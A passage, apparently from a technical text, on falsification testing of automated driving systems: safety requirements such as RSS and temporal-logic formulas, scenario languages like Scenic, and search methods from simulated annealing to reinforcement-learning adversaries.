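A minimum distance is the easiest requirement to write, but it ignores speed. A gap of 5 m is normal in a traffic jam and dangerous at 30 m/s. *Time to collision* accounts for speed by dividing the gap by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 20 m that closes at 10 m/s leaves 2 seconds. To require at least 2 seconds, engineers can write the predicate as gap − 2 × closing speed ≥ 0, which avoids dividing by zero when both cars go equally fast. However, this rule allows a car to follow 5 m behind another when both drive at 30 m/s, because the gap isn't closing until the car in front brakes.

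*Responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, covers that case. It requires a gap large enough for the rear car to stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as it can:

d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's reaction time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b_r is its minimum braking after that, and b_f is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. For two cars at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s², the gap is about 40 m. The requirement depends heavily on assumptions about braking. If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 m.

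RSS also assigns responsibility. If another driver cuts in 3 m ahead, a rule requiring a 5 m gap is broken at once, whatever the car does. Under RSS, the car must brake as the rules prescribe, and the driver who cut in is responsible for the short gap. This matters for falsification because a search that controls the other vehicles can easily produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Search-based Test-Case Generation* uses responsibility rules of this kind to find failures of an automated driving system.

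Traffic law is another source of safety requirements. Laws use ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into formulas. Halder and colleagues report that engineers either have experts formalise the rules or derive formulas from data. Exceptions are difficult to formalise. For example, a car may have to cross a lane marking to get round a broken-down vehicle, or use a cycle lane to avoid a crash. Halder and colleagues regard listing every such exception in advance as cumbersome and often intractable.

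One way to combine several safety rules is to rank them by importance. For example, when a car encounters a broken-down vehicle, avoiding a collision comes first, and the best path leaves the lane, passes the vehicle and returns. To compare two paths, the program checks the most important rule and considers the next one only if the paths tie. A weighted sum could not guarantee this order, because enough small violations of minor rules might outweigh a collision. A more flexible scheme, called a rulebook, leaves some rules unranked against each other, but it may not determine which of two paths is better.

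Halder and colleagues also turn the ranking into a single number. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and put the levels side by side like digits, with the most important rule on the left. If each rule has ten levels, violations of 0, 3 and 7 give 037, and violations of 1, 0 and 0 give 100, which is worse. Two violations of the same rule count as equal if they round to the same level. Halder and colleagues use this number to plan a path, but a tester could use the same ranking to avoid counting a lane departure as a failure when it prevented a crash.

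### Translating sentences into formulas

Most requirements start as sentences, which often leave something out. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a signal x₂ must decrease for the next 30 seconds if another signal, x₁, exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds. The sentence doesn't specify the size of the decrease or make clear when the 30 seconds begin. Their program, ClarifySTL, prompts the user to clarify such gaps before it writes a formula. On DeepSTL, a set of machine-generated English requirements, its formulas matched 67% of the symbols in the reference formulas, compared with 53% for the best earlier system, which didn't prompt users for clarification.

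Yet the formula in the paper's own illustration is wrong. The user answers that x₂ should decrease by 0.5, starting when x₁ first exceeds 0.2, and the program produces

F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)

This requires x₂ to be below 0.5, not to fall by 0.5. The window [0,30] also starts at the beginning of the run, because the second operator is not nested inside the first. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) found that ChatGPT made similar mistakes. Given five ambiguous sentences, it returned 14 formulas, 11 of which matched a valid reading. Its main error was attaching a condition to the wrong time.

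Units and arithmetic make this harder. A requirement to be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89) in metres and seconds. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with many such requirements. People who checked 100 English examples judged 53% of Claude Opus 4.7's formulas correct. The paper's own model, also called ReasonSTL, is much smaller and was trained to use conversion tools. It also reached 53%. An automatic comparison had accepted only 26% of Claude's formulas, partly because it rejects correct formulas that are written differently from the reference.

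In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on linear temporal logic, a simpler language without numerical signals. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra correctly translated 97% and 96% of commands for a mine rover. On a harder set with many nested formulas, they scored 74% and 73%. A program checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the reference, so differences in form did not count as errors.

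A wrong translation is usually still a valid formula, so the falsification tool will run without an error. If the formula is too strict, the tool reports harmless runs as failures, and if it is too lenient, it misses real failures. Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by writing a few short traces that should pass and a few that should fail, then computing their robustness values. Fang and colleagues used a similar check to compare formulas with reference formulas. On DeepSTL, ClarifySTL's formulas gave the same verdict as the reference on 83% of the sampled traces.

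### Requirements on perception

Some requirements are hard to formalise even when everybody understands them. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Nobody knows a formula over pixel values that separates pictures of cars from all other pictures, which is why people train networks for the task.

Seshia's solution is to specify the outcome, such as the minimum distance for the emergency brake, instead of what the system should perceive. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so a program can compute the distance without recognising anything in an image.

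This works well in a simulator, but on a real road somebody has to measure the distance, and the car's own measurement may come from the network under test. Judging whether the system met the requirement can also take perception. For example, a robot might have to hold a cup until it reaches the table, and "holding" has no obvious definition in terms of positions and forces.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines such concepts by example. A pretrained network converts each camera image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes usually get similar lists. An engineer supplies reference images of the concept, and the predicate holds if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of at least one reference image. The margin is a threshold minus the distance to the closest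 reference embedding, so "always", "eventually" and "until" work as before.

In one example, the requirement is that a robot's gripper never grasps an object, and the reference images show the object not grasped. The distances over four time steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The margin falls from 0.082 to about −0.02, and the gripper violates the requirement at the last step, when it grasps the object.

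The threshold comes from recordings in which the true answer is known for every image. One method chooses the value that best balances missed and false detections. A more cautious method takes the largest distance at which the concept applied in each recording, sorts these distances, and picks one near the top, for example the 18th smallest of 19 for a miss rate of at most 10%. In a simple navigation task, the cautious method raised the share of true events that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

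Kapoor and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when there are no errors. The score was between 0.80 and 0.85 in the navigation task and averaged 0.81 on recordings of real robots, but was only 0.59 when a simulated robot sorted blocks. The method is less accurate when the network gives similar embeddings to scenes that differ in a way that matters for the requirement.

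The logic was built for monitoring. If it were used for falsification, a search that minimises the margin could find images that the embedding network represents badly, even though the robot did nothing wrong. The limit on missed detections also depends on new runs resembling the recordings used to set the threshold, whereas a falsification tool searches for unusual runs.

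## Describing the scenarios to be searched

A specification defines what counts as a failure, but a search also needs a set of scenarios to choose from. As in the desert road example, testers describe each scenario with a few meaningful quantities, such as the positions and speeds of the cars, the moment a pedestrian steps into the road, or the density of the fog. The simulator turns these into the camera images or laser scans that the system under test receives.

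Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, call the set of possible combinations a *semantic feature space*. They tested their falsification toolkit, VerifAI, on a simulated car that had to change lanes to avoid some traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began the lane change once the estimate fell below 15 m. The toolkit could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the test car changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car. In the feature space, the search only had to change one value to recolour the car, whereas a search that altered pixels would have had to recolour it consistently in every camera frame.

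### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words. Their example is a car following a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with variables and gives each one a range. The curve might have a radius of 500 to 900 m, and the car might be 20 to 80 m behind the truck. A *concrete scenario* gives each variable a single value, such as a radius of 700 m and a distance of 35 m.

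Engineers need all three to get from the sentences experts use to discuss hazards to the numbers a simulator requires. One car manufacturer derived logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system from a United Nations regulation, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025). *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus criteria for passing and failing. In falsification, these criteria come from the specification.

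### A pedestrian who hesitates

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios. Each time a tester samples from a Scenic program, the result is one concrete scenario. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used it to test a car that ran Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates partway and then walks on. A simplified program for this situation could look like this:

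```
behavior Hesitate(delay, walk, pause):
    do Stand() for delay seconds
    do Walk() for walk seconds
    do Stand() for pause seconds
    do Walk()

ego = Car on approachLane, with behavior TurnRight
ped = Pedestrian at corner,
    with behavior Hesitate(Range(7,15), Range(4,7), Range(1,3))

require (distance from ego to ped) > 10
```

The first five lines define what the pedestrian does. "Ego" stands for the car under test, and names such as Walk and approachLane refer to definitions elsewhere. Range(7,15) draws a number between 7 and 15, with every value equally likely. The pedestrian therefore waits 7 to 15 seconds, walks for 4 to 7 seconds, pauses for 1 to 3 seconds and walks on. At the 1 m/s that Fremont and colleagues chose, the first walk covers 4 to 7 m. They also fixed the car's starting position, whereas this version places it at a random point in its lane.

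Because the program draws values at random, it defines a probability distribution over scenarios. For example, the pedestrian waits between 10 and 12 seconds in a quarter of the samples, walks between 4 and 5 m in a third, and pauses for more than 2.5 seconds in a quarter. All three happen together in 1 sample out of 48. Fremont and colleagues sampled 1,294 scenarios from their program, and in about 2% of them the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which violated the specification. Two of the counterexamples they describe in detail have all three features. The 2% depends on the ranges the program draws from, and would probably be different if the pedestrian never paused for more than a second, so it doesn't show how often the car would fail in real traffic.

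The last line of the program is a constraint. If a sample places the car within 10 m of the pedestrian, Scenic discards it and draws another. The remaining scenarios keep their relative probabilities. In a minimal example from *Scenic* (2018), the first description of the language, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the line "require x > 0.5" makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1. If a tester writes "require[0.5]" instead, Scenic checks the condition with a probability of only 50%, so it holds in at least half of the scenes on average. Other forms of the command apply to the whole run and can, for instance, discard every simulation in which the car never enters the intersection.

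Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic* that placing 12 cars completely at random would produce cars that face sideways or overlap. Scenic therefore has built-in constraints. By default, it puts cars on a road and points them in the direction of traffic. It also rejects scenes in which objects overlap, lie outside the simulated area or are invisible to the car under test. Testers have to switch off the visibility rule for a hazard that is hidden at first, such as a child behind a parked van.

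A tester can also leave some values without a fixed distribution and let a search algorithm choose them from the results of earlier runs.

### The OpenSCENARIO standards

The industry association ASAM publishes two very different standards under the name OpenSCENARIO. A file in OpenSCENARIO XML lists step by step what each road user does and what triggers each manoeuvre. A simulator can execute it directly, but developers have to spell out the variants they want to test. A description in OpenSCENARIO DSL states what should happen and leaves the details to other software. Many researchers treat such a description as a fourth level, the *abstract scenario*, between the functional and logical levels. Scenic also covers many variants with one program, but the programmer still has to specify each road user's behaviour.

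*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an overtaking manoeuvre as an example of the DSL. One car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, moves into the lane on its left, gets ahead of the other car, and ends 5 to 10 m in front of it in the same lane. The description doesn't specify speeds or steering angles, so a program has to find some that fit.

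The program RoadLogic first divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps. A logic solver looks for a sequence of moves on this grid that matches the description and obeys some general rules, such as a ban on collisions. A motion planner then drives simulated cars through the resulting waypoints, which adds realistic acceleration and steering. Finally, a monitor checks the simulated run against the original description, and RoadLogic rejects the run if it doesn't match.

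Bartocci and colleagues generated ten simulations for each of seven descriptions, most of them within minutes, and all 70 matched their descriptions. But the simulations for any one description were very similar, because the solver tended to change only the last step of its previous plan. Choosing distances and other parameters at random before each attempt increased the variety, but some simulations no longer matched and other attempts ran out of time. The same planner drove all the cars in these experiments, whereas a car with its own self-driving software might not follow the plan.

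A scenario can also match the description without being the intended one. In one simulation, the rear car moved to the left lane and got ahead, and then the other car changed into the left lane behind it. This met every condition in the description, although it was not a normal overtaking manoeuvre. Adding a condition that the slower car must stay in its lane ruled this out.

### Experts, crash records and traffic rules

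Official safety tests mostly use scenarios written by experts. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has templates such as one car approaching another that brakes, and its testers vary a few numbers in each template. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) object that such templates miss factors in real crashes. For example, the braking template varies the two cars' speeds but contains no road works.

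They took their scenarios from crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Of 2,295 reports on automated vehicles, they kept the 235 that had a readable description and in which both vehicles were going straight or turning. They sorted these into 20 groups by road type, vehicle movements, road works and the wording of the description. For each group, the language model GPT-5.2 rewrote a description to suit the simulator and turned it into a map, speeds and starting positions. If the first simulation did not end in a collision, the model adjusted the numbers once to bring the vehicles closer together.

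Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched their group in road type, movements and road works. The adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that needed it. The other four needed no adjustment because the simulated car collided at once. All four contained road works, one of them by mistake, and the simple driving program under test reacted badly to traffic cones. A template without road works would not have revealed this. The model added movements that the simulator could reproduce, such as accelerating and then braking suddenly, and made up a plausible crash when a report lacked useful details, so the scenarios are not reconstructions of the crashes.

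Scenarios can also come from the specification itself. Many traffic rules have the form "if this situation arises, the car must do that", and a run in which the situation never arises passes without testing the rule. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates scenarios from the "if" part, written in linear temporal logic. In one example, the rule is that if the car starts behind a bicycle and is later in front of it, the car must keep a safe distance while passing.

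STADA works out the different ways the situation can arise. If the condition contains "A or B", it treats A alone, B alone and both together as separate cases. For each case, it builds a graph of the participants' relative positions, writes a Scenic program for the starting positions, and plans routes for all the vehicles. During the run, the other vehicles speed up or slow down to stay near the car under test. A monitor then checks whether the situation occurred.

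With about 80 simulations for each of two driving systems, STADA produced 12 of 15 physically possible situations. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, produced five. One of the three that STADA missed required the car to overtake using the oncoming lane, which neither driving system would do. The tester controls the environment but can only suggest a route to the car. Saha and colleagues report whether the situations arose, but not how often the cars then broke the rules.

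### Traffic models and language models

Models trained on recorded driving can generate natural-looking traffic from the start. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) turned recordings into a dataset of five types of collision. Their model first predicts how the car under test and another car will be positioned at impact, then generates a path that brings the other car to that position. The tester can choose the type of collision and the time until it happens.

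In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change ordinary traffic as little as possible to make it dangerous. They took half of their starting scenes from recordings and generated the other half with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic movements step by step. An STL formula describes the attack, for example a car that cuts in at a short distance. The program first changes the attacker's path while the car under test keeps to its original one. It then keeps the attack unchanged and calculates how the car under test could respond.

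This order matters because, when a single optimisation controls both cars, the goal of keeping the tested car safe can also push the attacker away, so the attack never happens. Zeng and colleagues counted a scenario as valid if the attack happened as intended, the tested car had a way out, and the attacker stayed on the road without hitting anyone else. In 400 attempts at cut-ins and sudden braking, 71% of their scenarios were valid. When they let the tested car's safety goals affect the attacker's motion too, the rate fell to 1%. A conventional weighted sum of goals, tuned separately for each type of scenario, reached 57%.

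Language models can write scenarios from a plain description, but the code is often unusable. Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4, by then an old model, to write a Scenic program for each of eight specifications. It had one attempt at each, and only three of the programs compiled. Zeng and colleagues had the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro write the mathematical goals for their optimiser directly, and at most 9% of the resulting scenarios were valid.

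They had more success when a language model wrote only the STL specification, because a program can check a specification before anyone runs it. Their checker rejects, for example, a formula that lets the tested car react before the attack is visible. It returns the error to the model, which can try up to three times to correct it. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the researchers could express with public data. However, a single valid scenario was enough for a type to count, and success rates for some types were low. Even with specifications from the researchers' own library, at most 13% of attempts at turns across the car's path were valid, as were about 15% of attempts at crossing pedestrians and cyclists.

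### Absurd scenes and unavoidable crashes

The main objection to searching for crashes is that an unrestricted search finds worthless ones. Some result from cut-ins that the car under test could not avoid, which responsibility rules are meant to excuse. The search can also produce absurd scenes, such as a truck swerving head-on into the car. Engineers learn nothing about the car from such crashes, and a search that stops at the first violation may end with one of them before it finds a real fault.

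Plausibility constraints remove the most obviously unrealistic scenarios. Scenic has rules against overlapping objects, and testers can also limit how hard other vehicles brake and turn. These limits apply to each movement separately, so a car that deliberately swerves into another can still satisfy all of them.

Some methods go further and penalise unusual behaviour. Zeng and colleagues measure how far the attacker's path departs from the original traffic. At each time step, they add the square of its displacement in metres to the square of its change in speed in metres per second, and they average this sum over the run. An attacker that is always 2 m from its original position and 1 m/s slower has a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5. The optimiser looks for an attack with a low penalty. *SaFeR* (2026) instead uses a model of human driving and lets the adversary choose only movements that the model rates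 as probable. Both approaches involve a compromise, because dangerous driving is unusual by nature. A penalty that is too strong also excludes the driver who runs a red light. A search can even make probability its main objective and look for the most likely failure.

Neither approach guarantees that the tested car could have avoided the crash, so several researchers check this separately. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate crash scenarios, has a simple rule. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment sampled in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

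v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where v is its speed in m/s and 6.5 m/s² is the assumed maximum braking. At 20 m/s this comes to about 32 m. The rule ignores reaction time, however. Suppose a stationary van becomes visible 40 m ahead. The rule classifies the collision as avoidable, but a driver who takes 0.6 seconds to react has only 28 m left and needs almost 31 m to stop. The paper itself describes the measure as weak evidence.

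Zeng and colleagues include reaction time in their definition of an avoidable scenario. There must be a physically possible path that follows the car's original movements until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable, then stays on the road and touches nobody, except when another vehicle hits the car from behind. Their optimiser finds this path using the attacker's future actions, which no driver can know, so they also tested a car that only braked in its lane after the delay. It avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios and never had to brake harder than 2.0 m/s².

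This answers the objection for those scenarios, but it also means they were fairly easy. Cars can brake about four times as hard, so a planner that crashes in one of these scenarios has a serious fault, but passing them does not test it near its limits. According to Zeng and colleagues, a constant in the attack formula determines how hard the car has to brake, so testers can raise the difficulty by changing it.

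Other methods try out possible responses. *RiskStage* (2026) builds candidate responses by combining changes of speed with sideways movements. It keeps a scenario only if the car would crash on its recorded path but at least one response avoids both the attacker and the surrounding traffic. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reruns each scenario with an expert driving program in control. If the expert gets through, the crash was avoidable. The filter may discard some useful tests, though, because a better driver might get through scenarios where the expert fails.

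Keeping only scenarios with avoidable crashes also removes tests that engineers may want. A car that cannot avoid a collision can still brake and hit the obstacle at 20 km/h instead of 60. Testing whether it does so requires scenarios with unavoidable crashes and a specification that limits impact speed.

### Hazards outside the chosen parameters

The search over three numbers on the desert road could not find failures in rain, and the Scenic program has similar gaps. Its pedestrian always walks in a straight line at the same speed, so however many samples we draw, we won't learn how the car responds to a pedestrian who turns back or a child who runs. VerifAI could find the problem with the orange car only because somebody had decided to vary the car's colour.

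Rules that keep scenarios realistic can also exclude hazards. One of RoadLogic's general rules forbids plans in which a moving vehicle stops completely, although cars do stop in traffic. Bartocci and colleagues ask which assumptions belong in the visible description of a scenario and which a tool may apply to all scenarios automatically. I think any rule that could hide a hazard belongs in the description, where a tester can see and remove it.

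Adding parameters helps, but it greatly enlarges the search space. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and ten parameters give 10 billion. Testers also have to think of a hazard before they can add a parameter for it. Crash records contain hazards that nobody had thought of, but testers can use them only if the simulator can reproduce them. Parashar and Fan left out crashes in which a vehicle was reversing because their simulator could not easily recreate them, so their tests cannot show whether a car would notice a van backing out of a driveway.

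## Searching for a scenario that breaks the requirement

For a requirement φ and a scenario with parameters x, the minimisation problem behind falsification is:

minimise ρ(φ, M(x)) over all permitted x

The simulator M returns the trace M(x) for scenario x, and ρ is the robustness value of that trace. The search can stop at the first negative value.

The usual way to minimise a function is to calculate its gradient and move in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Here the gradient is rarely available, because most simulators return a trace without derivatives. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that the score also has kinks and many local low points, because it consists of nested minimums and maximums. Most tools therefore learn about the system only by running it.

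In *ROMAN*, a paper on generating traffic violations, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed an average of 87 seconds to evaluate one scenario in the CARLA simulator. At that rate, 1,500 simulations would take about 36 hours.

### Ten numbers for a car

For example, the transmission car has a limit of 120 during its first 20 seconds. The seven throttle settings range from 0 to 100 and are 8.3 seconds apart. The three brake settings range from 0 to 325 and are 25 seconds apart. The program joins each set of settings with a smooth curve before it simulates the car.

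A violation requires nearly full throttle and hardly any braking. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the ten numbers must fall within the best 5% of their ranges. A random candidate then has a 0.05⁶ chance of meeting that condition, or 1 in 64 million.

Suppose a search has reached the near miss described earlier, with full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking. Its score is +0.42. The third throttle point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle starts closing before the 20 seconds end. If the search raises the throttle at the fourth point to 100, the throttle stays fully open until 25 seconds. The car then receives the same input during the first 20 seconds as it would with full throttle throughout, so the score falls to −0.21.

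The search still has to find that the fourth throttle setting is the one to change. The first three are already at their maximum, and the brake settings are at their minimum. The last two throttle settings only affect the curve after 25 seconds, so changing them doesn't change the score. Search methods differ mainly in how they use past runs to find a useful change.

### Sampling without feedback

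Random sampling doesn't use the results of past runs to choose the next scenario. If a fraction p of all scenarios violates the requirement, it takes 1/p runs on average to find a violation. By chance, it also misses some parts of the scenario space and tests others repeatedly.

A Halton sequence spreads the samples more evenly. For a parameter between 0 and 1, it visits 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, which keeps dividing the remaining gaps. For a second parameter it uses thirds and ninths, so the two don't rise and fall together. Adaptive random testing also places new samples far from old ones. *AIM* (2024), a paper on security testing, explains that similar inputs tend to fail or pass together, so a distant input is more informative. But spreading samples out helps little when there are many parameters, because even two values for each of the ten numbers above give 1,024 combinations.

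### Using earlier scores

*Simulated annealing* keeps one current scenario. It changes the scenario slightly, runs the new version, and adopts it if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it still adopts the new version with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. A rise of 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at T = 1 and less than 1% at T = 0.1. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a scenario that no small change improves. But because it keeps only the current scenario, it can return to areas it has already explored, and as T falls it may get stuck at a scenario that doesn't have the lowest score.

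The competition tool ATheNA uses simulated annealing guided by a weighted average of two scores, one generated automatically and one that an engineer writes by hand, for example to favour a high throttle. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022), which introduced the tool, found that the weight affected the success rate for 34 of 39 combinations of requirement and assumptions. For these, the success rates with the best and worst weights differed by 2 to 62 percentage points, and an engineer testing a new system doesn't know the best weight in advance.

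The *cross-entropy method* draws scenarios from a probability distribution and updates the distribution after each round. It might draw 100 scenarios, select the ten with the lowest scores, and fit a new distribution to those ten. If their first throttle settings average 85, the next 100 draws centre on 85 instead of 50. After a few rounds, most draws come from the most dangerous region found so far. But if failures occur in two separate regions, the distribution may shrink around one and miss the other.

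*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for each untested scenario. One common rule is to run the scenario where the prediction minus twice the uncertainty is lowest. A scenario with a prediction of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1 gets 0.3, while one with 1.0 and 0.6 gets −0.2, so the program runs the second.

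This makes good use of a small number of slow simulations. But the calculations themselves become slow after thousands of runs, and the model needs much more data when there are many parameters. It also assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, but a tiny change in throttle can trigger a gear change and make the score jump. An algorithm called Part-X handles such jumps by dividing the space into regions and fitting a separate model in each.

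### Evolution and fuzzing

Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios. In each generation, it runs them all, selects those with the best scores, and creates new ones by changing individual values or combining two scenarios. *Fuzzing*, a technique from software security, also changes promising inputs, and often treats an input as promising if it reaches code that no earlier input reached.

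Early fuzzers for automated driving include AV-Fuzzer (2020), which looked for collisions caused by changes in the routes of nearby vehicles, and DriveFuzz (2022), which looked for faults related to road conditions and terrain. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of Apollo, the open-source driving system. They read its code to find how it moves between driving situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign. They combined 30 such transitions with movements of one other vehicle to create 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then mutated the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed.

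In nine hours, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults, while random testing found four, all in the first three hours. When Kim and colleagues removed either the genetic algorithm or the systematic starting scenarios, SafePlanner found seven in each case. The choice of starting scenarios therefore contributed about as much as the genetic algorithm.

### Replacing the simulator with a cheap model

A *surrogate model* predicts the trace or the score without running the full simulator. The program fits it to some initial simulations, searches it thoroughly, and simulates only the best candidate. If the candidate doesn't break the requirement, the program adds the result to its data and fits the surrogate again.

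How well a surrogate guides the search depends on whether it is accurate near the inputs that violate the requirement. ARIsTEO, another competition tool, used a linear formula that predicts each output from recent inputs and outputs. One transmission requirement limits the car's speed to 50 in the first 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. In the 2026 competition, when tools could freely choose the input shape, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials and ARIsTEO found none. This may be because a linear formula represents gear changes poorly.

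FReaK uses a more elaborate surrogate, with extra variables that let a linear formula describe more complicated behaviour. It then calculates which input gives the lowest score. FReaK was the best competitor on 20 of the 21 specifications that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues took from the 2025 competition.

Predicting only whether a test will fail seems easier. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, selected 6,122 simulated tests of a lane-keeping system, half of which had made the car leave its lane, and trained programs to predict the outcome. The predictions were best when the programs were given both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour, such as its speed and steering. But nobody knows the car's behaviour until the test is running, so only the programs that use the road alone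 can predict the outcome of a new test without simulating it.

### Adversaries trained by reward

The methods above fix the scenario before the run. An adversary trained by *reinforcement learning* can change it during the run. At each step, it receives the state of the traffic, chooses an action such as making the car in front brake, and receives a reward, for instance a larger one when the gap shrinks. In Q-learning, one of the simplest versions, a table holds an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, the program updates the estimate:

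Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, an old estimate of 2, a reward of 5 and a best next estimate of 4, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (5 + 3.6 − 2) = 2.66. Adaptive stress testing also often trains its adversary by reinforcement learning, but it looks for the most likely failure.

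*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) reported that MORLOT, a tester based on Q-learning, found significantly more violations than random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and traced the advantage to a default setting that made the random tester detect collisions only from calculated distances. These distances often stayed just above zero when the simulator's sensors registered a collision. In a left-turn scenario, random testing found an average of 5.50 violations without the sensors and 15.35 with them, compared with 16.35 for MORLOT. With the sensors on, the two methods did not differ significantly in the share of requirements they broke.

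Giamattei and colleagues then gave the adversary a single objective and replaced the table with a neural network, which doesn't need to sort speeds and distances into a limited number of states. This adversary did significantly outperform random testing. Reinforcement learning can therefore help, but the adversary needs a consistent reward and enough runs to learn from it.

ROMAN uses rewards to train a generator that produces the whole scenario before the run starts. The generator is a neural network of the type used in language models. Chi and colleagues trained it on 12,800 scenarios from LawBreaker, an older tool that uses a genetic algorithm, and gave higher rewards for more serious breaches of Chinese traffic law. A second network estimated the reward in about a hundredth of a second, with an average error of 7%, so the training itself didn't need the simulator.

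In tests on Apollo, ROMAN's scenarios led to an average of 6.4 violations at intersections of two-way roads, compared with 5.9 for a newer competitor called ABLE and 4.1 for LawBreaker. Only ROMAN produced a violation of the overtaking rule. However, the reported training times of 2.3 to 4.1 hours exclude the time needed to simulate the 12,800 training scenarios. At 87 seconds each, this would take one machine almost 13 days.

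### Gradients through the simulator

Some simulators are differentiable, meaning a program can apply the chain rule backwards through every time step, from the score to the scenario parameters. If the robustness value is also smoothed, a single run gives the effect of every parameter on the score. For the near miss above, the gradient would show that raising the fourth throttle setting lowers the score and that the last two settings have no effect.

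Gradient-based search requires derivatives for the whole loop, including the controller and any program that renders camera images. At a gear change or a collision, the outcome can jump, and the gradient before the jump doesn't reflect what happens after it. In long runs, the chain rule multiplies many factors, so the gradient can become extremely small or extremely large. Even an accurate gradient leads only to the nearest low point, so testers still have to start from several scenarios.

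### How VerifAI connects the parts

VerifAI, the toolkit that found the problem with the orange car, runs this loop with four modules. The first describes the space of scenarios, either as ranges and lists of values or as a Scenic program. The second, the sampler, picks a concrete scenario and sends it to the simulator over a network connection. The simulator returns a trace, and the third module, the monitor, scores it. If the run violated the specification, VerifAI stores the scenario in the fourth module, an *error table* with a row for each counterexample and a column for each scenario parameter.

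Dreossi and colleagues divide the samplers into passive ones, which ignore the scores (such as random sampling and Halton sequences), and active ones, which use them (such as the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation). The error table can also guide the sampler towards particular areas, such as parameter values that recur among the failures. Since VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, testers can switch samplers without changing the simulator or the specification.

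### The ARCH-COMP competition

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition between falsification tools compares these methods most directly. Besides the transmission, the magnet and the steam condenser, the 2026 models were an engine's fuel controller, five cars following one another, the system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, a pacemaker, and a set of artificial models.

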